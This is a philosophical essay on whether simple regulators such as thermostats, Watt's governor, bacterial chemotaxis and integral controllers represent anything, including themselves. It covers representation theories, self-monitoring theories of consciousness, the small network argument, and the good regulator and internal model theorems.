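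This has an odd consequence for self-representation. Without the designer's purpose, the coil most plausibly indicates its own temperature, since the candle heats the coil and not the room. Some hair dryers contain a similar strip that cuts the power when the dryer overheats. Unlike the thermostat's coil, that strip represents a state of the device that contains it, but only because its makers meant it to indicate how hot the dryer is.

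Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, reviews a book in which the philosopher William Ramsey denies that such a function is enough for representation. Ramsey's counterexample is the firing pin of a gun. It responds reliably to the trigger, and the gunsmith put it there for that reason, yet it represents nothing. Ramsey also imagines planting a tree for its shade. The length of the shadow depends on the position of the sun, and he chooses the tree because of that dependence, but he uses the shadow only as shade.

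Dretske can answer the tree example, because Ramsey wanted the shadow for its coolness, not for what it indicated. The firing pin is a harder case for him. If a gun goes off when dropped, nobody thinks the pin has misrepresented the trigger as pulled. It is not obvious why a coil heated by a candle should count as misrepresenting the temperature when the pin does not count as misrepresenting anything.

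Ramsey counted a state as a genuine representation only if it works as part of a model that the system uses in place of the thing itself to solve a problem. A thermostat's coil does not meet this standard. The Kalman filter's position estimate comes much closer, because the filter calculates the next estimate before a reading arrives.

### Regulators that nobody designed

If a thermostat's function comes from its makers, a regulator without a maker should be a clearer test of whether regulators represent anything. In mammals, certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, fire faster as the tissue around them warms, which triggers panting or sweating. When physiologists warmed only this region in animals with a normal body temperature, the animals responded as if they were overheated, and their body temperature fell. A candle held under a thermostat similarly makes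 it respond as if the room were warm, but no manufacturer decided what the neurons were for.

In Dretske's account, natural selection takes the designer's place. According to Tonneau, Dretske held that a state of an organism represents something if it responds reliably to that thing and has the biological function of doing so. Animals whose neurons responded to body temperature kept that temperature within a safe range and left more descendants. On this view, the warmed neurons misrepresent the animal's temperature whatever any observer thinks. Dretske did not call such states beliefs, because he used that word only for states that get their role through an individual's learning.

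Fever shows that a system can have a large control error without an estimation error. During an infection, chemical signals raise the hypothalamus's set point for body temperature, so a patient at 38 °C may shiver and feel cold. The control error is large because the set point has moved, but the neurons' estimate of body temperature may still be accurate.

Body temperature is also a state of the animal that contains the neurons, and we don't have to redraw a boundary to count it as one. If Dretske is right, every mammal represents one of its own states, even when deeply asleep, through a mechanism that functions much like a thermostat. This is only part-to-part representation, since nothing in the mechanism has to recognise the temperature as the animal's own.

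Bacteria provide a case with no nervous system at all. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs that it breaks off with random turns, and it turns less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising. Molecules of the chemical bind to receptors on the cell and reduce the activity of an enzyme that triggers turns. Two other enzymes adjust the receptors by adding and removing small chemical tags, and more tags mean more activity. One adds tags at a roughly steady rate, and the other removes them only from active receptors. If m is the number of tags and A the activity, then in a simple model

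m′ = a − bA

where a and b depend on the amounts and speeds of the two enzymes. The number of tags can stop changing only when A = a/b, whatever the concentration outside. This is integral control, and the tags do the job of the stored value in the cold store's controller. After a while in a uniform solution the cell turns at its usual rate again, and the number of tags has come to match the concentration. Because the tags change slowly, the cell in effect compares the concentration now with the concentration a short time ago.

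The number of tags could misrepresent the surroundings, but it is unclear when it does. Bacteria also gather around α-methylaspartate, a chemical that binds to the receptor for the nutrient aspartate but does not feed them. The number of tags is then accurate if its function is to track whatever binds to the receptor, but inaccurate if its function is to track food. The two nearly always occurred together for the cells' ancestors, so natural selection does not obviously favour either description. A thermostat's function is derived from its makers' intentions, but they can at least tell us what it is.

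In *Representing Time of Day* (2011), the philosopher William Bechtel treats a representation as a state inside a controller that carries information about the plant, or about something that affects the plant, and that the controller uses to regulate the plant. On his view, the controller's history does not matter, so one that had evolved by chance, without selection, would still contain representations. His main example is the circadian clock, a chemical oscillator inside a cell with a period of about 24 hours. Light sets the clock, and other parts of the organism use it to time their activity. The clock can be wrong. For example, in a traveller who has just flown from London to Tokyo in winter, it indicates two in the afternoon when the local time is eleven at night, and the traveller's alertness follows the clock.

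### The governor and its equations

Bechtel first worked out this view in 1998, in reply to the philosopher Tim van Gelder's argument about Watt's governor. Many cognitive scientists then thought of the mind as something like a digital computer that operates on internal representations. In 1995 van Gelder proposed the governor as a better model, because it controls an engine well and, he argued, does so without representing anything. He took a representation to be a state that stands in for another state of affairs under a general scheme, and so lets a system behave appropriately towards it. The angle of the governor's arms seems to stand in for the engine's speed in this way. Van Gelder called this idea attractive but misleading.

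Van Gelder had several reasons for denying that the governor's arm angle represents engine speed. He argued that calling a state a representation should help to explain what the system does, and the two equations that link arm angle and engine speed already explain the governor. He also held that correlation alone does not make a representation, as the puddle shows, and that when it matters most there is not even a simple correlation. When the engine jumps from 60 to 66 revolutions per minute, for instance, the arms at first lag behind at 34°. He described the arms and the engine as continuously influencing each other, and thought "represents" too crude a word for that relation.

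The argument from lag is the weakest of these. Horsman and colleagues answer that the arms have inertia and that every part of the loop takes time to act. A thermometer just carried in from the garden shows the wrong temperature for a minute or two, but it still represents the temperature. If anything, the lag helps Bechtel, because it means the arms can misrepresent the engine's speed.

Bechtel replied to the argument from explanation by asking what each part of the governor does. The flywheel's speed cannot move a valve by itself. Watt added the arms because they rise and fall with the speed and a linkage can turn that motion into a movement of the valve. The arm angle is therefore a vehicle, the speed is its content, and the valve is its consumer, the part that uses the vehicle to adjust its own behaviour.

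Tonneau thinks that van Gelder and Bechtel disagreed because they meant different things by "representation". That seems only partly right, because van Gelder's own definition fits the governor's arms rather well. The formula cos θ = g/(lω²) is a general scheme that pairs each arm angle with a speed, and the governor responds appropriately to the engine because the arms follow its speed. Whether it helps to call the arms a representation is still disputed.

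The philosopher Anthony Chemero allowed that one could describe the arms as Bechtel does, but asked what the description adds for someone who already has the equations. In the example of the engine that suddenly speeds up, the starting angle and speed determine how the arms and valve will move. Adding that the arms at 34° falsely represent a speed of 60 changes none of the numbers.

Bechtel can explain something that the equations omit. In the equations, arm angle and engine speed are just two quantities that affect each other, so they don't show that Watt added the arms to measure the engine and not the other way round. But the same kind of explanation applies to a gun's firing pin. A finger on the trigger cannot reach the cartridge, so the gunsmith adds a part that transmits the pull. Bechtel can exclude the pin because a gun does not regulate anything, but it is still unclear why regulation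 should make a part that carries an influence into a part that represents something.

In 2010 Nielsen accepted Chemero's challenge, and held that a representational account could add something only if it was as detailed as the equations. He solved the equation for the arms to find the speed:

ω² = (θ″ + rθ′ + (g/l) sin θ) / (sin θ cos θ)

The speed depends on the arms' angle, how fast the angle is changing, and how fast that rate is changing. This answers the argument from lag. Just after the engine speeds up from 60 to 66 revolutions per minute, the arms are still at 34° and not yet moving, but they are accelerating outward at about 3.8 radians per second per second. With arms 0.3 m long, the formula then gives 66 revolutions per minute, not the 60 that the angle alone would give. Nielsen concluded that the two accounts are not rivals, because the equations describe how the governor represents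 the speed.

There is a difficulty, though, if a representation must also have a consumer. The valve moves with the arms' angle θ alone, and neither θ′ nor θ″ appears in the equation for the engine, Iω′ = μ cos θ − F. The arms' angle, velocity and acceleration together give the exact speed, but no part of the governor combines them. Nielsen could reply that the valve follows the arms over time, so their velocity and acceleration soon affect how far it opens. Even then, the valve is responding to a succession of angles, each corresponding to a speed at which the engine is no longer running. Nielsen's formula also fails at speeds too low to lift the arms, because its numerator and denominator are then both zero.

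### The engine as the governor's user

Horsman and colleagues approach the question through Abstraction/Representation theory, their account of computation. In this theory, a physical system computes when something uses it to find the result of an abstract calculation, as when a person has a machine add 01 and 10 instead of working out the sum. Three conditions must hold. A representation must connect physical states with abstract ones. Running the system and reading off its state must give the same result as doing the calculation, within some tolerance. And something must own the representation and want the result. This owner, which they call the representational entity, need not be human or conscious.

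Horsman and colleagues treat the engine as the user of the governor's calculation, since no person reads the result. The engine supplies its speed to the governor and gets back a correction to its steam supply. The governor calculates only the difference between the actual and the desired state, but they think this is enough to show that it contains computation. In their view, van Gelder therefore chose a bad example of a system that doesn't compute. They do not claim that the governor is a computer, because its output is a physical change in an engine rather than an abstract answer.

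Even if Horsman and colleagues are right about computation, this does not settle what the governor represents, because their representation relation runs from physical objects to abstract ones. When they apply it to the governor, the abstract speed ω represents the physical height of the collar. An astronomer can likewise represent a planet by a number without making the planet about anything. Van Gelder's denial concerned two physical states: he denied that the arm angle was about the engine's motion. Horsman and colleagues do say in passing that the collar's height represents the speed, and they argue that saying so helps explain why the linkages are designed as they are. But that is Bechtel's argument, and it is open to the same objections with or without the theory of computation.

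In an older car without a thermostat, the driver turns a knob whenever the cabin feels too hot or too cold. Horsman and colleagues use the same diagram for this as for a digital thermostat, with the driver in the controller's place. The driver certainly represents the cabin's temperature, but we cannot determine from the diagram whether the thermostat does too.

Horsman and colleagues describe the user, the plant, as a proxy for the engineer who designed it, who is the real representational entity. The governor's representation then belongs to the engineer, much as Dretske said of the thermostat's strip. In bacterial signalling, by contrast, they take the bacterium to be its own representational entity. Two quite different theories thus divide the cases in nearly the same place, between devices whose functions come from their makers and organisms whose functions do not.

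### What the arm angle would be about

Suppose the arm angle does represent something, because Watt gave it a function. The most immediate candidate for what it represents is the speed of the governor's own spindle, which directly moves the arms. If the belt from the engine to the spindle slips, the engine may run at 66 revolutions per minute while the spindle turns at 60 and the arms settle at 34°. The angle then matches the spindle's speed but not the engine's. Watt wanted to control the engine, which is a reason to think the angle represents the engine's speed.

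The valve's function suggests that the arm angle could represent the load instead, since on Weinberger's description the governor's job is to match the steam to the load. When a worker connects another loom, the angle for a moment still matches the speed but no longer matches the load. Both readings fit the mechanism, but there is an error only if the angle represents the load.

The angle is also an instruction, because it sets the valve. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls states that both describe and direct "pushmi-pullyu" representations. At 34° the arms could mean that the engine is running at 60, that the valve should be open by a certain amount, or both.

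The governor partly determines the engine's speed, since the formula for the settled speed, ω² = gμ/(lF), includes the length of the governor's arms as well as the load. One could therefore treat the speed as a state of a single system made up of engine and governor. The arm angle would then represent a state of the system it belongs to, which is again part-to-part representation. Bechtel's account instead counts the speed as a state of the plant, outside the controller, but the mechanism is the same on either description.

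The angle does not represent the governor on any of these readings. Suppose both balls work loose and slide 3 cm further out along their arms, with the linkage unchanged. The arms swing outward, as they would if the engine had sped up, and partly close the valve. The engine slows and settles at about 57 revolutions per minute instead of 60. Since the load alone determines the settled angle, the arms return to 34°, where they were before the balls slipped.

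## Self-monitoring theories of consciousness tested on small devices

When the balls slip along a governor's arms, the governor does not detect the fault because no part of it monitors the arms. An engineer could add one that does. Several philosophers think mental states become conscious through a similar arrangement, in which one process in the mind monitors others. Their critics reply that small devices can monitor themselves too, so both sides have had to say more exactly which kind of monitoring matters.

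### Armstrong's inner scanner

The philosopher David Armstrong gave the self-monitoring theory of consciousness its best-known modern form in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968). He held that introspection gives us beliefs about our own minds, just as perception gives us beliefs about our surroundings. In his view, a mental state is conscious when its owner introspects it. Closer To Truth's *Armstrong's Higher-Order Perception Theory* describes this introspection as an inner scanning mechanism.

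Armstrong's example is a driver who realises, after hours on a monotonous road, that he has driven for miles without being conscious of it, though he steered, braked and changed gear throughout. Armstrong thought the driver had lacked awareness of his own mental states. Stoljar, in *Armstrong's Just-so story about Consciousness*, answers that the driver had also stopped attending to the road and the gears, so the example does not show that monitoring one's own mind makes the difference between conscious and unconscious driving.

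Armstrong's account of purpose resembles feedback control. He defined a purpose as an "information-sensitive mental cause". The desire to be warm, for instance, causes behaviour, and it changes when the person learns that the room is warm. Someone walking to a pub needs information about where he is. Someone doing a sum in his head needs information about which stage he has reached, and Armstrong argued that this information must be "fed back" to the purpose that drives the calculation. He concluded that purposive thinking logically requires introspection.

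A pocket calculator can meet the self-monitoring requirement if we read it literally. To multiply 37 by 24, it might first work out 37 × 4 = 148, then 37 × 20 = 740, and then add the two to get 888. Between steps it has to store the 148 and a record that the first step is complete, then read that record to select the next step. An ordinary thermostat doesn't monitor itself in this way, because its feedback is about the room.

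In the abstract of *Armstrong's Just-so Story about Consciousness*, Stoljar worries about every account that explains consciousness as sensitivity to one's own states, because such sensitivity could occur at the "sub-personal" level, in processes the person knows nothing about. Armstrong could reply that the agent must become aware of the stage reached, not merely contain a record of it. But he introduced the inner scanner to explain that awareness.

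### An ordinary computer that monitors itself

The philosopher Georges Rey (1983) argued in *A Reason for Doubting the Existence of Consciousness* that an ordinary computer could do the monitoring that such theories require. A computer can track which programs it is running, how much memory they use and whether one has stopped responding, and it can act on these records. Few people would call it conscious on that account. Rey concluded that if the best available account of consciousness also applies to machines that nobody considers conscious, perhaps the word does not refer to anything real. Most philosophers who use this kind of counterexample conclude only that the criterion is too weak.

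William Lycan, who defended a version of Armstrong's theory, answered that Rey's computer does not refute it because monitoring comes in degrees. A computer that monitors itself only a little, like Rey's, would be only very slightly conscious, so it would be no surprise that people hesitate to call it conscious at all.

A theory on which consciousness comes in degrees needs a way to measure them, and the simplest measures give strange results. A laptop checks the temperature of its processor many times a minute and keeps accurate figures on hundreds of running programs. Its owner does not know the temperature of her own brain. If the degree of consciousness depended on how much of itself a system monitors, or how accurately, the laptop would be more conscious than she is. A defender of such a theory can say that only the monitoring of mental states counts, but then has to decide which states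 of a computer are mental.

Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, proposes a measure that avoids this result. On his measure, consciousness varies with the complexity of both the self-reflection and the mind it reflects on. His limiting case is a short computer program that prints the question of whether it feels like something to see red, then prints an answer computed by a rudimentary self-reflective function. The program and the laptop both score low because there is so little in them to reflect on. Tomasik also points out that, on a loose enough definition, any event that influences another has a "higher-order thought" directed at it, which leaves no point on the scale below which consciousness is absent. He accepts this because he doesn't think consciousness is an objective property with a definite boundary. Theorists who think it is one still have to say where monitoring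 begins.

### Kriegel's three conditions

Same-order theorists try to answer this question by tying the monitoring state closely to the state it monitors. Kriegel sorts their theories by how close the tie is. In the strictest version, the two states are identical. In a second, a person's awareness of an experience is a logical part of the experience, as believing that the weather is nice is part of being glad that it is nice. In a third, the state has two parts, one of which represents the other. Kriegel sees some promise in the third version because the two parts might be causally related, in the way that boiling an egg makes it hard. But he suspects that this version differs only in words from higher-order theory, since both require a monitoring state and a monitored one.

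In *Subjective Consciousness* (2009), Kriegel argued that a conscious state represents itself, and that this self-representation must be non-derivative, specific and essential.

- It is **non-derivative** if the state has its content in its own right, and not because someone interprets it or assigns it a meaning.
- It is **specific** if the state represents this particular state, and not just a group or kind to which it belongs.
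- It is **essential** if the state represents itself as itself, and not under a description that it happens to fit.

Three sentences on a wall can illustrate the last two conditions. "Every sentence on this wall is in English" is about itself only as one of a group, so its self-representation is not specific. "The longest sentence on this wall is in English" is specific because it picks out one sentence, itself. But its self-representation is not essential, because if someone paints a longer sentence underneath, it will be about that one instead. "This very sentence is in English" meets both conditions. All three are derivative, because their words get their meaning only from the practices of English speakers.

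No state of an ordinary thermostat represents itself, so the device fails before any of these conditions applies. Its coil tracks the temperature of the room. A designer could easily change that by fitting a green lamp next to the words "This lamp is green". The lit lamp would then represent itself, and would do so wrongly if the plastic yellowed with age. It would represent itself specifically and, as far as the words go, essentially. Only the requirement that content be non-derivative excludes it, because the glow is about the lamp only through the label.

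An evolved regulator can meet that requirement. If Dretske is right about biological functions, the heat-sensitive neurons in a mammal's hypothalamus represent temperature regardless of how anyone interprets them. The strict theory still excludes them, because their firing represents body temperature and not the firing itself. The two-part theory comes closer to including them, because a neuron's own temperature affects how fast it fires, so one could treat its temperature and firing as two parts of a single state, one of which tracks the other. But the neuron fails the specificity condition. Animals die when their bodies overheat, not when one cell does, so natural selection gave the firing the function of indicating the body's temperature, and the cell's own temperature is only a sample of that.

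The heating controller that checks its own sensors comes closer still. Its alarm and its temperature reading are separate states, so it also needs the two-part theory. As built, it fails because its makers gave the alarm its meaning. Suppose evolution had produced the same circuit in an animal, to detect when one of its senses had gone wrong. As with thermometers, the alarm could be specific if the circuit compared three temperature senses instead of two. But the circuit would identify the faulty sense by the nerve on which the signal arrives. If a surgeon swapped two nerves, the alarm would concern the other sense, and if she connected a nerve from a different animal, the circuit would treat it the same way. The circuit would therefore fail the essential condition.

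Much therefore depends on what "essential" requires. A running program can refer to itself without a description by requesting its own identification number from the operating system. The operating system returns the number of whichever program made the request, so the reference cannot pick out the wrong program. If this kind of reference is enough, an evolved circuit with a similar device for labelling its own states might meet all three conditions. If a system must also recognise the state as its own, the condition requires first-person representation, the hardest of the four senses to define without circularity.

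Raymont (2005), in *From HOTs to Self-Representing States*, gives a reason to prefer same-order theories, on which a conscious state represents itself. A separate monitor can report on something that does not exist. A heating controller, for example, may go on displaying a warning about a thermometer that someone has removed. Similarly, a higher-order thought that one has a headache could occur without the headache, and David Rosenthal, the leading higher-order theorist, accepts that the subject would notice no difference. Yet his theory holds that the conscious state is the one the thought represents, and in this case there is no such state. Rosenthal replies that the conscious state may be merely notional. Raymont finds this unacceptable, because when someone seems to be consciously thinking, the thinking is a real event. If a state represents itself, what it represents must exist whenever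 the state does. But the same is true of a lamp with a label describing its own colour. The label can be wrong about the colour but not about whether there is a lamp, so this guarantee does not distinguish minds from devices.

### The small network argument

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, extended Rey's strategy against self-monitoring to theories of consciousness based on the brain. For each of several theories, they described a network of a few neurons that meets the theory's criterion but few people would call conscious. If recurrent processing, in which signals travel back to earlier neurons, were enough for consciousness, two neurons connected to each other would be conscious. If competition in which one neuron wins were enough, a network of seven would be conscious: three competitors, three that supply input and one that controls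 how closely the input must match.

One argument against theories that locate consciousness in a closed loop of perception and action uses a thermostat with two neurons. A sensory neuron responds to the temperature and excites an output neuron, which operates the heater switch. Signals between the neurons run only one way, but the loop closes through the room, because the heater changes the temperature that the sensory neuron detects.

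This network is simpler than most real thermostats. Its output depends only on the present temperature, so it has a single switching point. To give it two, one can let the output neuron excite itself. Suppose that it fires whenever

19.5 − T + y > 0

where T is the temperature in °C and y is 1 if the neuron was already firing and 0 if it was not. The neuron then starts firing below 19.5 °C and stops above 20.5 °C. Its connection to itself is recurrent, so this version of the household thermostat also meets the criterion of any theory that relies on recurrence alone.

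Theorists usually respond by adding a requirement, and Herzog and colleagues answer several of these. If the theory also requires attention, a handful of extra neurons can supply that input. If it requires a large number of neurons, one can imagine ten billion of them in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, which seems no more likely to be conscious than a line of three. If it requires complexity, they describe nine neurons in three weakly linked clusters. Each neuron's state is a string of binary digits, and each cluster agrees on the digits one at a time by majority vote. The first vote takes 100 milliseconds, the second 50, and each later vote half as long as the one before, so the cluster can agree on any number of digits within 200 milliseconds. The number of possible states, and with it the measured complexity, can therefore grow without limit.

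The nine-neuron network shows that a tiny system could score highly on the proposed measure, but it does not show that nine real neurons could. The tenth vote would have to finish in about 0.2 milliseconds, while a single nerve impulse lasts about one millisecond.

Herzog and colleagues suggested in a single sentence that similar considerations apply to higher-order theories. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) explained how in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*. They reviewed thirteen theories against four criteria, one of which concerns what a theory implies about networks of fewer than ten neurons. A theorist who denies that such networks are conscious must add a condition, which may explain more than the original theory did. A theorist who accepts that they are conscious needs a way to determine which systems are conscious. Experiments cannot provide one, because they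 compare cases in which a person does and does not consciously perceive something, and no such comparison is available for a few neurons. The theorist must also explain why a brain that contains billions of small networks seems to have only one consciousness.

Doerig and colleagues argue that the implications of higher-order theories depend on what a higher-order thought is. If it is just the second stage of a two-stage computation, the theories imply that any two-stage computer program is conscious. If it is thinking in the everyday human sense, the theories do not yet specify what other systems would need to have it.

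A programmable thermostat could run a two-stage program. The first stage sets a variable to 1 when the temperature is below 19.5 °C, and the second sets another variable to 1 whenever the first variable is 1. The second variable might be described as the thermostat's thought that it is representing the room as cold. McCarthy's reason for denying that thermostats have beliefs about their beliefs applies here too, since the second variable always matches the first and doesn't change what the device does. It would be useful only if the two could differ, for instance if the second stage could mark the first as unreliable. This requirement excludes the two-stage thermostat but admits a controller that checks its sensors. It may also admit any learning system that compares a predicted reward with the one it receives.

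### Michel and Lau's reply

In *Higher-order theories do just fine*, Michel and Lau reject both of these readings of "thought". On Rosenthal's theory, they say, a higher-order state must be thought-like, meaning it must represent using concepts, but it need not be a conscious thought. Whether small networks can represent using concepts depends on one's theory of concepts, and Michel and Lau doubt that they can. This requirement excludes the thermostat, but a demanding theory of concepts would also exclude cats, dogs and infants.

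Michel and Lau put more weight on their own theory, perceptual reality monitoring. On this theory, a mechanism in the brain judges whether activity in sensory areas reflects the world. It must distinguish activity the brain generated itself, as in imagination, from activity caused by an outside stimulus, and meaningful signals from noise. Most importantly, it must send the results to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions.

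Simple devices can do something like the first two tasks. The Kalman filter on the cart separates the movement that its command should have caused from the rest, and it discounts the rest according to its estimate of the sensor's noise. Separating self-caused movement from other movement differs from separating imagination from perception, but a crude version of the latter is also easy to build. A camera system that generated test images could check whether its shutter had been open when each image appeared. So these devices are excluded because they lack the general system for belief and decision.

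It is easier to judge whether this condition is principled by comparing it with one that is not. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, whom Tomasik quotes on Reducing Suffering, wanted his higher-order theory to exclude a computer in which one program oversees another. He therefore required that the first program act on the world and receive information about the results, and that the overseeing program understand what the first is trying to do. Tomasik objects that contact with the world may make the system's reasoning correct but gives no reason why the reasoning should feel like anything. A further problem is that the self-checking heating controller heats a real house and measures the result, so only the requirement of understanding excludes it. Van Gulick calls this the "Extra Conditions Problem". Theorists add conditions to sort the cases correctly, but it remains unclear why those conditions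 should matter to consciousness.

Michel and Lau have a better answer than Rolls. On their theory, the purpose of reality monitoring is to influence what a creature believes and does, so a monitor must pass its output to a system that reasons. This requirement comes from the theory itself, independently of the small network argument. But it concerns the system around the monitor, not the monitor itself. If the same filter were placed in a cart without beliefs and in an animal with them, only the animal could meet the requirement, even if the filter represented its own errors equally well in both. Their reply therefore defends a theory of consciousness but does not distinguish regulation from self-representation.

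It also depends on a clear distinction between systems that form beliefs and systems that do not, and McCarthy and Searle disagreed about whether a thermostat has beliefs. Michel and Lau thought that the AI systems of their time fell short of general reasoning, but they allowed that a machine could in principle meet all their conditions. Experiments on whether language models can report their own states now bear on part of the question of whether a machine can meet those conditions.

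### Experience without self-monitoring

The philosopher Dan Lloyd proposed small artificial neural networks as models of conscious experience. One of his examples was NETtalk, a network that learned distinctions among the sounds of English. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, David Chalmers asked why one should stop at small networks, and whether a thermostat might be conscious. Lloyd required that distinctions within the model match distinctions in the world as we experience it, and a thermostat captures the distinction between hot and cold.

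The question was partly a joke at Lloyd's expense, but Chalmers's argument was serious. He went through the usual criteria for conscious experience and found each too strong or too vague. Requiring reportability would exclude cats and dogs. The ability to think about one's own experiences seems to him a mark of reflective consciousness, since a dog might well see without having any concept of seeing. Complexity matters only for what it enables a system to do, and nobody has specified what that is. The most essential feature of a process such as colour vision seems to be that it makes certain discriminations and makes them available for controlling behaviour, which even a very simple system might do.

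In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers considered a thermostat with three states, which lead it to heat, cool or do nothing, and suggested that it might have correspondingly simple experiences. He did not claim to have proved this, and did not suppose that the thermostat would have thoughts or a sense of self.

Rey's computer was meant to show that self-monitoring is not sufficient for consciousness. If Chalmers's thermostat has experiences, self-monitoring is not necessary either, because the device discriminates hot from cold without representing any of its own states. A higher-order theorist can reply that Chalmers reasons by small steps from dogs to mice, flies and "simpler systems", and that a series of small steps can cross a real boundary. Chalmers did not think the thermostat explained anything about experience. He concluded that a model of processing can explain abilities but not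 why any processing comes with experience, and that making the model more complex would not help.

### A theory that admits some controllers

Afshin Khadangi wants a criterion that excludes the thermostat without relying on complexity or self-monitoring. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, published in September 2026, sets out his theory of "causal liability", which holds that a subject is a physical process that has to bear the consequences of its own choices. He uses "choice" broadly, for any point where the process determines which of several alternatives will happen. To be a subject, the process must meet four conditions.

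1. Its later states descend from its earlier ones through an unbroken physical chain.
2. The process itself settles which alternative occurs, even if something outside it prompts the choice.
3. The outcome of one choice affects a later choice by the same process.
4. The consequences fall on that very process, and not on a replacement that carries on from a record of it.

Khadangi says that affecting one's own future is not enough, since a thermostat changes the temperature it will later detect, and a falling stone changes where it can fall next. A thermostat can also be replaced without loss, and he argues that its switching need not alter the internal organisation that produces its later switching.

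Khadangi's own clarifications make it doubtful that his conditions exclude the thermostat. The third condition does not require learning, and a short-lived internal state can satisfy it. A thermostat with two switching temperatures has such a state, because the position of its switch determines which of the two will trigger the next change. Khadangi also holds that a process can still be a subject when a copy of it exists, and that only an actual replacement breaks the chain. By the same reasoning, a thermostat does not fail the fourth condition merely because someone could swap it. The thermostat does have very little history, only the position of one switch, but Khadangi declines to set a minimum.

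The cold store's integral controller is a stronger candidate because its running total of past errors affects every later command. Replacing it does interrupt control: if an engineer installed a new unit with its total at zero while heat was leaking in at the usual rate of 1, the controlled variable would rise to about 0.16 above its set point before the new unit had accumulated enough error to bring it back. Khadangi acknowledges that controllers that keep learning are, like bacteria, harder cases than thermostats. He grants minimal subjecthood to any of them that "robustly" meets his conditions, but adds that this would not imply reflection, language or anything like human suffering. He doesn't say how robustly a controller that stores only one number would have to meet them.

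His weaker claim is that the four conditions identify which physical process would be the subject, if there is one. His stronger claim is that meeting them is necessary and sufficient for minimal experience, and he calls this a conjecture that does not follow from the weaker claim. Someone who accepts only the weaker claim can grant that the cold store's controller meets the conditions and still deny that it experiences anything.

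The stronger claim also allows several subjects in one body. Herzog and colleagues asked what would happen if two separately conscious networks of three neurons each were connected. Khadangi would cut the connection, at least in principle, and check whether each part still meets the conditions alone. If both do, he counts them as two subjects, even if they belong to the same animal. He admits that finding many such parts in a creature that otherwise seems to be one subject would count against the stronger claim.

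Self-representation plays almost no part in this theory. Khadangi holds that an elaborate self-model is neither necessary nor sufficient for minimal experience, and that a minimal subject might have very poor access to its own states. The cold store's controller would be such a subject if his conjecture were true, although it tracks a heat leak, not itself.

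## Theorems on whether a regulator must contain a model

Since 1970, mathematicians and engineers have proved several theorems to the effect that a good regulator must contain a model of the system it regulates. The theorems use the word "model" in quite different senses, and none of them implies that a system that regulates itself must model itself. Several theorists have held the general view that anything that regulates a system well must contain a model of it. This would explain why the value stored in the cold store's controller comes to match the heat leak, although no sensor measures the leak. On the same view, each mammal would have to contain a model of itself, because mammals regulate their own temperature.

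### What Conant and Ashby proved

The best-known claim comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that designers of regulators must make models. They added that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently.

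Their proof concerns what happens in a system, what the regulator does, and the outcomes the two produce together. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the outcomes vary little and zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose a controller senses whether the weather is cold, mild or hot, and can heat a room, cool it or do nothing. If it heats on cold days, cools on hot days and does nothing on mild ones, the room is always at 20 °C and the entropy is zero.

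If the controller sometimes heats on cold days and sometimes does nothing, and the two actions lead to different outcomes, then always choosing the action that leads to the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so this controller is not the best possible. The best possible controller's actions on cold days must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one of them and drop the rest without raising the entropy. Doing the same for every event in the system leaves a rule that assigns a single action to each event. Conant and Ashby call a regulator a model of the system when its actions follow such a rule.

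The title refers to every good regulator, but the proof covers only the simplest of the best ones. Suppose that on cold days, running a stronger heater with the window ajar brings the room to 20 °C just as the usual method does. A controller that tosses a coin each cold morning to choose between the two methods regulates perfectly, yet the weather does not determine its action. Conant and Ashby knew about such regulators and described them as "unnecessarily complex". The mathematician John Baez, quoted in a comment on Wentworth's (2021) post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, got stuck in Conant and Ashby's paper because it does not state its hypotheses and conclusion clearly, and he worked out his own version of what it might mean. Wentworth argues in the post that the theorem's claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about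 them.

Even for the simplest regulators, being a model in this sense can require very little. If a cellar stays at 12 °C in any weather, the simplest perfect regulator of its temperature never acts. It still follows a rule, which assigns "do nothing" to every event, so it counts as a model of the weather.

Low entropy is also a strange measure of success. One commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a town whose streets fill with rubbish unless someone works against it, with uncertain results. By this standard, a regulator that does nothing is better than one that tries to clean up, because the outcome is perfectly predictable. Another commenter replies that Conant and Ashby defined "good" only as good at keeping the output regular. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it gives the word "good" in the title a rather unusual meaning.

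Conant and Ashby were not thinking mainly of thermostats and governors. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* uses a thermostat as the standard example, but one that measures fluctuations in the outside temperature. Ordinary thermostats measure the room, so they can act only after the room has changed. Conant and Ashby called this kind of regulation primitive and contrasted it with a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. The cow's skin senses the cold and its body produces more heat before its blood has cooled, so its brain temperature rises at first.

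Conant and Ashby thought their theorem also covered regulators that act on errors, but in a weaker sense, because such a regulator gets its information only through the system it regulates. Its actions must then be a function of the system's state. This fails for a thermostat with two switching temperatures, because at a temperature between them, such as 20 °C, the heater may be on or off. The rule holds only if the room's recent history counts as part of its state.

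Wentworth repaired the theorem by changing the task so that a regulator summarizes some data and later acts using only that summary and a new input. Suppose a controller reads a thermometer at six in the morning and must decide at seven whether to heat, with no second reading. If the set point is always 20 °C, it needs to store only whether the room was below 20. If the occupant may choose 18, 19, 20 or 21 at seven, it must store which of five ranges the temperature was in. If the occupant may choose any set point, it must store the temperature itself. According to a summary in the comments, a regulator that performs as well as possible and stores no more than it needs will hold all the available information about the system, provided that every difference in the system matters to some later task.

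This result is more plausible than the original, and it applies to what people usually call a model. But the regulator has to store so much because its later tasks vary, and a household thermostat has only one task. The thermostat reads its coil continuously, so it never has to store the temperature.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more exact result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in the mid-1970s for systems that obey linear equations. Under this principle, a controller that cancels a given kind of disturbance exactly, and still does so if the plant differs slightly from its description, must contain a process that changes in the same way as the source of the disturbance.

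A constant disturbance d, such as the heat leak into the cold store, obeys d′ = 0. The store's integrator obeys z′ = 4x, where x is the error, so z′ = 0 once the error is zero. The stored value z and the heat leak then follow the same equation, and in this sense the controller contains a model of whatever keeps the leak constant.

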